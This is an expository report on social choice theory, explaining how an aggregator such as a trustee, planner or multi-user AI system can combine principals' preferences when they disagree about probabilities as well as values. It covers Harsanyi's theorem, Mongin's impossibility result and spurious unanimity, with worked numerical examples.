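# Aggregating principals who disagree about facts as well as about values

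## Beliefs, utilities and the case where everyone agrees on the facts

Preference aggregation is the study of how to combine several people's rankings of options into one. Economists took it up to evaluate public policy, where a government has to pick one budget or one road for millions of citizens. A trustee acting for a family faces the same problem, and so does an AI system that takes instructions from several users. In this report, the people served are the principals, and whoever forms the single ranking is the aggregator. Economists often call the aggregator the "social observer" or "planner".

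Principals can disagree about values, as when one wants trade and another wants quiet. They can also disagree about facts, such as whether a new bridge will bring trade. The classical theory of social welfare mostly left out factual disagreement. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that the founding theorems of welfare economics assume buyers and sellers are certain of what they trade and agree about it. Mongin and Pivato also read Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, on combining individual rankings, as assuming that the people doing the ranking agree on what the options are. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, introduced uncertainty, but for people who assign the same probabilities. That case has a clean answer, though stating it requires some formal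 definitions.

### States, outcomes and acts

The standard description of a choice under uncertainty comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), first published in 1954. A *state* of the world is a description of everything relevant that the person choosing is unsure about. An *outcome* (Savage wrote "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state.

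Savage illustrates states, acts and outcomes with an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, must go into the omelette or go to waste. The two states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. Breaking it straight into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if it is good, and no omelette and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first yields a six-egg omelette if it is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. An act in this sense is a function from states to outcomes, so two options with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

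The scheme also covers more complicated cases. A cook who also does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette needs four states instead of two. A plan that includes later decisions ("break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong") counts as a single act, chosen once. So does a policy, a rule specifying what an agent does after each possible history of observations.

### Splitting a preference into a belief and a utility

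Suppose a person can rank all acts. Savage laid down seven conditions of consistency on such a ranking. Behind one of them lies what he called the sure-thing principle: a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would, should buy it without knowing who will win. From the seven conditions Savage proved that the person ranks acts as if by a calculation. With k states, the value of an act f is

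EU(f) = p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ)·u(f(sₖ)).

Here p(s) is the probability the person gives to state s, and u(x) is a utility, a number for how good the person considers outcome x. The total is the *expected utility* of the act, and the person prefers the act with the larger total.

Savage derived both p and u from the ranking rather than assuming them. This matters when people disagree, because an aggregator can separate a person's beliefs from their values if their preferences over acts are sufficiently orderly. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes the split as one rendering of the commonsense distinction between beliefs and desires.

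Only one probability function fits a given ranking, but the zero and unit of the utility function can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain how utilities are assigned. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and set the utilities of those at 1 and 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the number s at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Indifference at one half gives strawberries a utility of 0.5, while willingness to trade a strawberry for a slim chance of a banana puts their utility close to 0. Assigning different values to the endpoints would change the numbers but not their relative spacing. A 7 on one person's scale and a 5 on another's are therefore not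 comparable as they stand.

### Utility that does not vary with the state

The formula assumes that u(x) depends only on the outcome x, so the same outcome is equally good in every state. Utility of this kind is called *state-independent*, whereas utility is *state-dependent* if the value of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs.

Savage illustrated this difficulty with a picnic. The picnicker has money for a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. If the outcomes are owning the suit and owning the racket, the picnicker's preference between them depends on the state, since the suit is better if the picnic is near water and the racket is better otherwise. Savage replied that this description mistakes acts for outcomes. Buying the racket is an act, while the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket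 while the friends swim. He thought that if outcomes are described in this much detail, no news about the state will change a person's preferences among them, and he made this one of his postulates.

Without the assumption of state-independence, nobody can tell a person's beliefs from their values by looking at their preferences. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains tomorrow and winning £10 if it stays dry. The natural reading is that she gives rain a probability of 50%, which assumes that money is worth the same to her in either weather. But a probability of 30% fits just as well if £10 is worth 7 units to her in the rain, when she will want a taxi, and 3 units on a dry day, since 0.3 × 7 and 0.7 × 3 both equal 2.1. If the same ratio of 7 to 3 holds for other sums of money, no bet on the weather can distinguish the two descriptions. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian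 Aggregation*, notes that no observation can refute state-independence, yet without it the evidence doesn't settle what people believe, which is awkward for anyone who wants to treat factual disagreement specially. The theory below keeps the assumption.

### Respecting what everyone prefers

The least one might ask of an aggregator is that it not overrule its principals where they all agree. Economists call this the Pareto principle, and it comes in three forms. For any two acts f and g:

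- *Pareto indifference*: if every principal is indifferent between f and g, so is the aggregator.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every principal strictly prefers f to g, so does the aggregator.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference holds and, in addition, if every principal finds f at least as good as g and at least one strictly prefers it, the aggregator strictly prefers f.

If one principal is indifferent and all the others prefer the same option, the strong form requires the aggregator to prefer that option too, but the weak form does not.

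The timing of the principals' judgments also matters. The forms above are *ex ante* principles because they compare acts, which people rank by their own beliefs and utilities before they know the state. An *ex post* principle compares outcomes, as people rank them once the uncertainty has gone. One person's two rankings can differ even if her values stay the same. On Friday she may sensibly prefer going to the beach the next day, and on Saturday, after sitting there in the rain, wish she had gone to the museum.

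An ex ante aggregator combines the principals' rankings of acts, which reflect both their beliefs and their utilities. An ex post aggregator combines only their utilities for outcomes, so it must choose probabilities separately before it can rank acts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi built on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, which is older than Savage's. In it, people choose among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with the probabilities already attached. Mongin and Pivato compare this setting to roulette, where every player faces the same odds, and Savage's to horse racing, where each bettor forms their own. Because Harsanyi worked with lotteries, shared probabilities were part of his framework from the start.

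Suppose that n principals rank lotteries by expected utility, that the aggregator does too, and that the aggregator satisfies strong Pareto. Then there are positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where Uᵢ is the expected utility of the lottery for principal i and W is its expected utility for the aggregator. The constant only shifts the zero. The number aᵢ is the *weight* of principal i.

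Such a sum respects agreement, because if every Uᵢ is higher for one lottery than for another, W is higher too. More surprisingly, no other rule does. For example, an aggregator that multiplied its principals' utilities for each outcome and then took the expectation would override a unanimous judgement in some cases.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short derivation. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Toss a fair coin. In the first scheme, heads gives each of them their favoured fruit and tails gives each a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Either way each person has an even chance of the fruit they like, so both are indifferent between the schemes, and by Pareto indifference the aggregator is as well. But the aggregator also ranks by expected utility. Writing Ann's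 fruit first, this gives

½W(apple, strawberry) + ½W(coconut, coconut) = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry).

If two coconuts have a value of zero, the value of pleasing both Ann and Bob is the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When Bob has a coconut regardless, the aggregator must follow Ann's ranking, so the value of pleasing Ann alone is her own utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so the aggregator's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. The argument requires Ann and Bob to agree about the coin. If Bob thought it was biased towards heads, he would prefer the first scheme, and the argument could no longer rely on both of them being indifferent.

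In 1955 Harsanyi assumed only Pareto indifference in his main text and suggested the stronger form in a footnote. Pareto indifference alone is enough to derive a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights can have any sign. An aggregator that aimed to make Bob as miserable as possible would satisfy the condition, since it is indifferent whenever Bob is. Strong Pareto excludes this aggregator. Harsanyi's original proof was faulty, according to Coulhon and Mongin (1989), who supplied another, but the theorem itself is not in doubt.

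The weighted-sum result still holds approximately if the aggregator departs slightly from its principals' unanimous preferences. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) considered an aggregator that, whenever every principal finds x at least as good as y, assigns x a utility no more than a small amount ε below that of y. He proved that the aggregator's utility for every option then lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with no negative weights.

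### An outing, with and without a shared forecast

Ada and Ben are spending Saturday together and have asked a friend to choose between the beach and the museum. Both put the chance of rain at 30%. Their utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 10, are as follows.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, dry | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Beach, rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Museum, in any weather | 2 | 10 | 12 |

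Ada's 2 for the museum means that she is indifferent between a certain visit there and a gamble with a 20% chance of a dry beach and an 80% chance of a wet one. Her expected utility from the beach is 0.7 × 10 = 7, against 2 for the museum. Ben's is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, against 10. They prefer different options, so the Pareto principle alone can't decide between them. With equal weights, the beach wins by 12.6 to 12, but if Ben has twice Ada's weight, the museum wins by 22 to 18.2. Both choices are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because it doesn't fix the weights. Setting them requires a separate judgement about how one person's gains compare with another's.

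The friend could have done the sum in a different order. Instead of working out each person's expected utility and adding, she could add the utilities for each outcome first, as in the last column, and then take the expectation: 0.7 × 18 = 12.6, the same figure. It has to be the same, because a shared probability factors out:

a₁·Σ p(s)u₁(s) + a₂·Σ p(s)u₂(s) = Σ p(s)·[a₁u₁(s) + a₂u₂(s)],

where u₁(s) and u₂(s) are the two utilities for whatever the act yields in state s. The left side is the ex ante calculation and the right side is the ex post one. While the principals share a forecast, the friend can respect everything they agree on and still be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, with their probability as her belief and the weighted sum as her utility.

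If Ben instead thinks rain is 60% likely while Ada still says 30%, his expected utility from the beach drops to 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Adding the two expected utilities with equal weights gives the beach 7 + 3.2 = 10.2, so the museum wins. If the friend adds utilities first, she needs a single probability of rain. The beach scores 12.6 and wins if she uses Ada's, but it scores 7.2 and loses if she uses Ben's.

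The two orders of calculation can now give different results, because there is no common p to factor out. Adding expected utilities still respects every preference that Ada and Ben share, but Mongin and Pivato explain that no single expected-utility maximiser can do this across all acts once two people differ in both beliefs and utilities. If the friend adds utilities first, she remains a coherent maximiser but may overrule Ada and Ben on something they both want. She has to either decide what to believe about the rain or find a way to act for them both without settling on one forecast.

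## Why no ordinary aggregate exists when beliefs differ

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved the general theorem behind the friend's dilemma and showed that some special cases escape it.

### The premises

There are n principals, and the aggregator is person 0. All n + 1 people satisfy Savage's conditions, including state-independent utility. Person i has belief pᵢ, utility uᵢ and expected utility Vᵢ. The aggregator also satisfies a form of the ex ante Pareto principle.

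These premises leave open how the aggregator arrives at p₀ and u₀. Mongin took one group of people whose preferences were fixed and asked whether any p₀ and u₀ would satisfy the premises. Arrow's theorem concerns a rule that must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking. A critic of Arrow can object to the conditions that link the rule's results in different cases, but Mongin's premises include no such conditions.

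An aggregator may have good practical reasons to work from rankings alone. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts before deciding which new policy to sell. The insurer does not know how to extract probabilities from them, so he asks each expert to rank the possible policies and tries to merge the rankings into one.

The theorem also needs some technical conditions, which ensure that people differ enough for aggregation to fail and agree enough for the Pareto principle to apply.

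- *Affinely independent utilities*: the equation a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b = 0 holds for all outcomes only if every one of the numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b is zero. In other words, nobody can build one person's utility function out of the others' by scaling, adding and shifting. When outcomes include lotteries, this amounts to saying that for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a strict preference while everyone else is indifferent.
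- *Independent probabilities*: no one's belief is a weighted combination of the others' beliefs, where negative weights also count.
- *Minimum agreement*: there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, strictly.

For two people, the independence conditions require only that their beliefs differ and that their utility functions be neither the same nor exact opposites (after any change of zero and unit). Minimum agreement matters because weak Pareto may otherwise impose no constraint. Two people with the same beliefs and exactly opposed utilities never both strictly prefer one act to another, so any aggregator satisfies weak Pareto for them.

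### Two kinds of dictator

Mongin calls a principal a *probability dictator* if the aggregator's belief is the same as that principal's, and a *utility dictator* if the aggregator's utility is the same, up to the choice of zero and unit. An overall dictator is both. These definitions require only that the beliefs or utilities match, not that the principal controls the aggregator.

Given minimum agreement, the results are as follows.

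| | Independent utilities | Independent probabilities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Probability dictator | Utility dictator | Overall dictator |
| Strong Pareto | Possible only if all beliefs are identical | Possible only if all utilities are identical | Impossible |

Pareto indifference alone gives nearly the same results as weak Pareto, except that it also permits an "inverse" dictator, whose utilities the aggregator reverses.

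Under strong Pareto, even dictatorship fails. Suppose the friend copies Ada's preferences. Ada is indifferent between some pair of lotteries while Ben prefers one of them. Strong Pareto then requires the friend to prefer that lottery too, but a friend who copies Ada would be indifferent.

### The proof for two people

The proof is easiest if an act can yield a lottery in some state, say a 40% chance of dinner if it rains. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced this setting in 1963, and Mongin uses it in the paper on experts. Everyone agrees on the lotteries' odds, though they may disagree about the weather. Savage's own setting has no lotteries, but his conditions imply that one can divide any event of positive probability into parts of any relative size, which serves the same purpose.

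Pick any outcome r and set the zero of all three utility functions there.

1. Expected utility is linear in the lottery odds, so Harsanyi's argument about fruit works for acts too. Pareto indifference therefore gives V₀ = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂. There is no added constant, because an act that yields r in every state scores zero for all three people.

2. Consider an act that yields the same outcome x in every state. Beliefs make no difference to its value, so

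   u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x).

3. Now consider an act that yields x in one state s and r in all the others. Only state s contributes to its value, so

   p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

4. Multiply the equation in step 2 by p₀(s) and subtract the equation in step 3:

   a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]·u₁(x) + a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]·u₂(x) = 0.

   This holds for every state s and every outcome x.

5. Hold s fixed. The multipliers of u₁(x) and u₂(x) are then two plain numbers that do not vary with x. Since the utility functions are independent, the sum can vanish for every x only if both numbers are zero. So each principal either has zero weight or gives state s the same probability as the aggregator does.

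6. If Ada and Ben assign different probabilities to some state, the aggregator can't match both of them there, so one of the weights is zero. They can't both be zero, because the aggregator would then be indifferent between all acts, which Savage's conditions exclude. One principal therefore has all the weight, and the aggregator takes over that person's belief in every state.

Weak Pareto with minimum agreement ensures that the remaining weight is positive, so the principal who holds it is an overall dictator. Strong Pareto requires both weights to be positive, which step 6 rules out.

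With more principals, the equation in step 4 gains one term for each person:

Σ aᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)]·uᵢ(x) = 0.

This explains the crosswise pattern in the table. If the utilities are independent, every term must be zero separately, so anyone whose belief differs from the aggregator's gets a weight of zero. If several principals share the aggregator's belief, the aggregator can add up their utilities as Harsanyi would. If the probabilities are independent instead, similar algebra shows that everyone with a nonzero weight has the same utility function apart from scale and sign, and that the aggregator's belief is a combination of their beliefs.

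### The proof in numbers

The friend now wants to give Ada and Ben a joint treat, either a concert or a dinner, and may let Saturday's weather decide which. The weather does not affect how much they would enjoy either treat. Ada still puts the chance of rain at 30% and Ben at 60%. The table shows each person's expected utility, with getting nothing set at zero, and the equally weighted sum of the two.

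| Act | Ada | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert for certain | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Dinner for certain | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Concert if it rains, otherwise nothing | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Dinner if it rains, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Concert if it is dry, otherwise nothing | 7 | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| Dinner if it is dry, otherwise nothing | 2.8 | 4 | 6.8 |

If the friend ranks acts by the last column, she respects everything Ada and Ben agree on. But no single probability of rain fits her ranking. A concert that happens only if it rains is worth 5.4 to her, and a guaranteed concert is worth 14, which implies a 39% chance of rain. For dinner the figures are 7.2 and 14, which implies 51%.

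Suppose the friend settles on one probability anyway and still sums the utilities. One arrangement is a concert if it is dry and dinner if it rains, and the other is dinner if it is dry and a concert if it rains. Ada values the first at 8.2 and the second at 5.8, while Ben values them at 7.6 and 6.4, so both prefer the first. The friend scores both arrangements at 14 whatever probability she chose, because the concert and the dinner each have a summed utility of 14. She is therefore indifferent between the arrangements, which violates weak Pareto because it requires her to prefer the first when Ada and Ben both do.

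Different weights could fix this comparison, but others would then fail. Ben is indifferent between the concert for certain and a 40% chance of dinner, since each is worth 4 to him. For Ada the concert is worth 10 and the chance of dinner only 1.6, so only she cares how a bet between those two prizes turns out. Ada puts rain at 30%, so she is indifferent between getting the concert if it rains and getting it if a 30% lottery comes up, with the chance of dinner otherwise in both cases. Ben is indifferent too, so by Pareto indifference the friend must be as well. If the friend gives Ada any weight, she must therefore put rain at exactly 30%. Swapping the roles of concert and dinner produces a bet that matters only to Ben, and if the friend gives him any weight, she must put rain at 60%.

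### Where the conflict does not arise

If everyone holds the same belief, every bracket in the proof vanishes once the aggregator adopts it, which is Harsanyi's case.

Identical utilities also avoid the problem. If Ada and Ben share a utility function u, then a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ is a constant times the expected value of u under a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, the friend puts the probability of rain at 45%, and she satisfies even strong Pareto. Doctors who want the same outcome for a patient but disagree about the diagnosis are an example.

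When two people's utilities are exactly opposed, an aggregate can exist whose probability lies outside the range of their forecasts. Minimum agreement rules this case out. Suppose Ben's utility is the negative of Ada's, and the friend gives Ada three times Ben's weight. The weighted sum of their expected utilities then matches that of a person with Ada's values who puts rain at 15%, below either forecast. The more likely Ben thinks rain is, the lower the friend's probability of rain, because Ben's utility is the negative of Ada's.

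Mongin showed that with three or more people there are further exceptions if the independence conditions fail. Suppose a third person, Cleo, values every treat at the sum of Ada's and Ben's utilities and puts rain at 90%. Give Ada a weight of 1, Ben 4 and Cleo 2. Their weighted expected utilities then add up to what one ordinary maximiser would calculate using a 70% chance of rain and a utility of three times Ada's plus six times Ben's. For a concert if it rains, for instance, both methods give 37.8. All three people differ in both belief and utility, all have positive weight, and strong Pareto holds. But the friend can't settle the weights on ethical grounds first and then find a belief to suit them, because with equal weights, for example, no belief works for these forecasts.

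Cases like Cleo's are more common than they seem. With only three outcomes (concert, dinner, nothing), at most two utility functions can be affinely independent, so a third person's always depends on the other two. In general, n independent utilities require at least n + 1 outcomes, so a million voters choosing among five outcomes could never all have independent utilities. They easily could if outcomes specified each person's income separately and people cared only about their own, because a small raise for one person would then not affect anyone else's utility.

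### Earlier versions of the result

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that derive a group's belief only from its members' beliefs and the group's values only from their values. If all the members have the same belief, the group adopts it. They proved that such a procedure can guarantee Pareto optimal decisions only if it takes the group's belief from a dictator. A defender of group rationality could still blame the separation of beliefs from values, and hope for a procedure that lets people's values influence how much their forecasts count.

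Two-person results ruled out that hope in the simplest case. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish (1989) asked who else could hold all the preferences that two expected-utility maximisers share. They assumed nothing about separate procedures for aggregating beliefs and values. Mongin credits them with the two-person version of the theorem, in the setting with lotteries. John Broome gave a two-person example for strong Pareto in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. He held that a defensible unanimity principle should concern what is good for people rather than what they prefer.

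Mongin then extended the analysis to any number of people in Savage's framework. The two-person theorem needs only that beliefs differ and that utilities are neither identical nor opposite. With three people these conditions are not enough, because everyone can differ and still have a joint representative, as Cleo's case shows.

### Asking less of the aggregator

Relaxing just one of Savage's conditions is not enough to save the strong Pareto principle. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, found that two of the conditions, P3 and P4, each conflict with it on their own. P3 is the postulate from Savage's picnic example about news of the state. Under P4, someone who would rather stake one prize on rain than on dry weather would do the same with any other prize they want.

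The friend who adds up expected utilities violates both P3 and P4. In the table above, dinner scores higher than the concert in the rain (7.2 to 5.4), but the concert scores higher in dry weather (8.6 to 6.8). Her preference between the two therefore depends on the weather, which breaks P3, although neither Ada's nor Ben's does. Her ranking also breaks P4, because she would rather bet on dry weather when the prize is a concert but on rain when the prize is a dinner. It looks like the ranking of a person with a state-dependent utility. Sprumont (2018) notes that Pareto and expected utility are compatible if the aggregator may have such a utility.

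The sure-thing principle could also be relaxed, a possibility Mongin left for others to investigate. Stéphane Zuber replaced it in 2016 with a much weaker condition on the aggregator and still found it difficult to respect everyone's preferences, according to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026).

A more promising idea is that people seldom have beliefs as sharp as 30% or 60%. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) represents each person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions that the person finds plausible. A person *unambiguously* prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If the ranking depends on which distribution is used, the person has no unambiguous preference between the acts. The aggregator has its own set of distributions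 and must follow any unambiguous preference that all the principals share.

This sometimes succeeds. Danan and colleagues assume that for each person there are two outcomes that only that person cares about, and prove that the aggregator's utility must again be a weighted sum. The aggregator's set of distributions must also lie inside the set of every principal with positive weight. In their example of a European climate policy, if the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%, the European Commission must use figures between 40% and 50%.

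Any figure in the overlap will do. If both governments unambiguously prefer a policy, it has the higher expected utility for each of them at, say, 45%, and so it has the higher weighted sum at 45% too. If the Commission used 55% instead, someone could construct a bet concerning only France that France favoured at every figure from 10% to 50% but the Commission rejected.

But if the French range were 10% to 30%, the ranges would not overlap, and one of the governments would have to get zero weight. If Britain were certain that the right figure was 45%, the Commission would have to adopt 45% as well or ignore Britain. Danan and colleagues describe a person with such a precise belief as forcing their certitude on society. Wider ranges make the Commission's task easier partly because people with wider ranges have fewer unambiguous preferences, which leaves less unanimity to respect.

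Nakamura found that even this success is fragile. In the model of Danan and colleagues a distribution is either plausible or not, with nothing in between. Nakamura allowed for degrees, giving each person a function c(p) that is zero for the distributions the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The person finds f at least as good as g if, for every distribution p,

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)).

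A large c(p) makes the condition easy to satisfy, so implausible distributions seldom prevent a preference. The class is very wide because it includes people who leave some acts unranked, and even people whose preferences are intransitive. It also includes ordinary expected-utility maximisers, for whom c is zero at one distribution and infinite everywhere else.

Nakamura proved that if the aggregator satisfies Pareto, its utility is once more a weighted sum with weights αᵢ ≥ 0, and that for every principal i and distribution p

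c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p).

The aggregator's function must equal zero at some distribution p. At that p, cᵢ(p) must also be zero for everyone with positive weight, so they must all share at least one most plausible distribution. Suppose Ada finds a 30% chance of rain most plausible and other figures gradually less so, while Ben's most plausible figure is 31%, with others again gradually less so. They agree about nearly everything, but the friend still has to give one of them zero weight.

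The same paper contains Nakamura's derivation of this conclusion from two requirements that are weaker than the Pareto principle. The aggregator must respect unanimous rankings of outcomes that are certain, and it must follow each person's ranking of acts whose stakes matter only to that person. The bets with the concert and the 40% chance of dinner fall under the second requirement. So deferring to Ada and to Ben on gambles in which the other has no stake would get the friend into difficulty, even if she never had to honour a bet between them.

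Relaxing the rationality requirements on the aggregator allows more ways to aggregate if the Pareto principle is also weakened slightly. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) kept individuals' beliefs precise but gave society a set of probabilities, with each act judged by its worst expected utility in the set. They replaced the full Pareto principle with two Pareto-type conditions and obtained a weighted average of everyone's utilities.

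### Which premise to give up

Mongin and Pivato sort the proposed solutions into those that keep only the ex ante criterion, those that keep only the ex post criterion, and those that compromise between the two. Relaxing the theorem's premises may offer a few other ways to avoid the impossibility.

One could accept the zero weights on the grounds that a principal with wild beliefs should have no say, but the theorem also applies when two principals' forecasts are 30% and 31% and neither belief is wild. One could also have the principals share their evidence, though this may not bring their forecasts together.

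Another option is to restrict the acts the aggregator has to rank, since the proof relies on ranking every conceivable bet, including ones nobody will ever offer. If the only options are the beach and the museum, the friend can follow any preference Ada and Ben share and still choose as an ordinary maximiser would. The more kinds of choice she has to make for them, the less this restriction helps.

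That leaves the two main premises, the ex ante Pareto principle and the aggregator's rationality. An aggregator that keeps Pareto cannot be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, though it could, for example, let its utility depend on the state. Mongin reports that most writers would rather keep the aggregator's rationality and drop Pareto. In the paper on experts Mongin leans the same way, with heavy qualification, because the aggregator there is a person like the insurer and should meet the standards that apply to other people. Dropping Pareto is also easier to accept if some unanimous preferences do not deserve respect. For example, Ada and Ben both want a plan that gives them a concert if it is dry and dinner if it rains, but Ada wants it because she expects the concert and Ben because he expects the dinner.

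## Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

Ada and Ben's agreement on that plan is an example of *spurious unanimity*, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. Unanimity is *genuine* when they also agree on the reasons. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in the obituary *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, credit Mongin with coining the phrase "spurious unanimity". He introduced it in a paper written for a 1997 conference. The paper had already influenced later work when a journal published it, almost unchanged, in 2016.

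The people in these cases can all be rational. Mongin assumed reflective people who can defend their preferences. Following Savage, he counted only a person's beliefs and utilities as reasons for preferring an act.

### A bridge that everyone wants

Mongin imagined a country, L, that is poor but not miserable, with centuries-old crafts and a way of farming that does little harm to the land. T, across the river, is growing rich fast but damaging its traditions and its environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it, and they all do. One group expects many goods, people and techniques to arrive from T and end a way of life they consider backward. The others think L is too small to interest T's businessmen. They expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient for the poor and to leave the old ways alone, which is what they want.

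If the second group believed the first group's forecast, they would oppose the bridge. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not use this agreement as a reason to fund the bridge. Dietrich gives a similar example, in which all the citizens of a state want to leave a union. Some hope that independence will open the state to the wider world, and others hope that it will isolate the state.

Mongin also put the idea into algebra. Let act a yield outcome c if event E happens and c′ if it does not, and let act b yield the same two outcomes the other way round. For anyone who maximises expected utility,

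EU(a) − EU(b) = [p(E) − p(not E)] · [u(c) − u(c′)].

The first bracket is positive for someone who thinks E more likely than not, and the second is positive for someone who prefers c to c′. If both brackets are positive for one person and negative for another, the product is positive for each, so they both prefer a.

In Ada and Ben's case, E is dry weather, c is the concert and c′ is dinner. Ada's figure is (0.7 − 0.3) × (10 − 4) = 2.4, and Ben's is (0.4 − 0.6) × (4 − 10) = 1.2. If Ben adopted Ada's forecast and kept his tastes, his figure would be −2.4 and they would no longer agree.

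### How small a disagreement is enough

Ada thinks the chance of dry weather is above 50%, while Ben thinks it is below. Mongin showed that in Savage's framework any difference in belief is enough to allow spurious agreement, provided the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. People with nearly identical forecasts will usually be on the same side of 50% about a given event, but Savage's conditions make events finely divisible, so there is always an event that one person puts above 50% and the other below.

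Suppose Ada puts the chance of dry weather at 70% and Ben at 69%. Add a spinner that both think has a 72% chance of stopping on red, whatever the weather, and let E be the event that the day is dry and the spinner stops on red. Ada gives E a probability of 50.4% and Ben 49.68%. With their tastes as before, both would rather have a concert if E happens and dinner if it doesn't than the reverse. There are infinitely many such cases, but the gains in this one are very small, about 0.05 for Ada and 0.04 for Ben on a scale where each person's favourite treat is worth 10.

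Mongin suspected that similar examples would arise in any theory that treats beliefs and desires as separate reasons for acting, as long as it covers a wide enough range of acts. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found one in which people share the same imprecise beliefs. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, face either state A or state B, and both regard every probability of A from 20% to 80% as plausible. The status quo is worth 0 to each of them. A reform is worth 30 to Ann in state A and −70 in state B, and for Bob these figures are reversed. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each expects the reform to do better at some plausible probability. Ann expects a gain of 10 from it if the probability of A is 80%, and Bob expects the same gain if it is 20%.

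If society has to respect this shared refusal, it can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform either, even though the reform lowers the sum of its members' utilities by 40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura considered groups in which each person has two outcomes that only that person cares about. They proved that an aggregator that always respects such refusals must ignore all but one person's tastes, unless all the people it gives weight to share one precise probability.

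### Why the agreement does not bind

Mongin's argument against deferring to spurious unanimity starts from three claims that he thinks any defensible version of the Pareto principle must satisfy.

1. The aggregator needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
2. People's preferences are not in themselves such reasons.
3. The aggregator may use only people's preferences and the reasons they have for them.

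Together, these claims mean that the aggregator can rely only on the individuals' own reasons. If those reasons conflict, the aggregator needs a principle for deciding between them, but under the third claim it cannot bring one in from outside. Mongin describes that claim as a form of individualism, in which the aggregator contributes no values or opinions of its own.

The second claim is the most contentious. Mongin defends it by pointing out that preferring reading to exercise doesn't give someone a claim to more public money for libraries, and he thinks the same holds if everyone shares the preference. People can also prefer what is bad for them, as smokers do, or overlook some of an option's effects. These examples show that other considerations can outweigh a preference, but not that a preference counts for nothing. A critic who gives even a little weight to preferences as such can say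 that the aggregator has some reason to build the bridge.

Conflicting reasons do not always undermine an agreement. Two doctors may both recommend rest based on incompatible diagnoses, and the patient would be sensible to rest. The doctors want the same outcome, so averaging their beliefs leads to the same advice. But if the friend adds up Ada and Ben's utilities, no single forecast would justify their plan.

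With a small change to the example, following their agreement makes things worse in the friend's view. Suppose their plan requires a tedious phone call that lowers each person's utility by half a unit. Ada still prefers it to the reverse, by 7.7 to 5.8, and so does Ben, by 7.1 to 6.4. Yet the friend knows that their utilities will add up to 13 if she follows their wishes and 14 if she doesn't, whether or not it rains. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, discuss this clash between respecting unanimity and choosing what is better in every state. They require the aggregator to follow these two criteria only where the two give the same ranking. The resulting rule mixes a weighted sum of people's expected utilities with an expected utility based on the aggregator's own belief.

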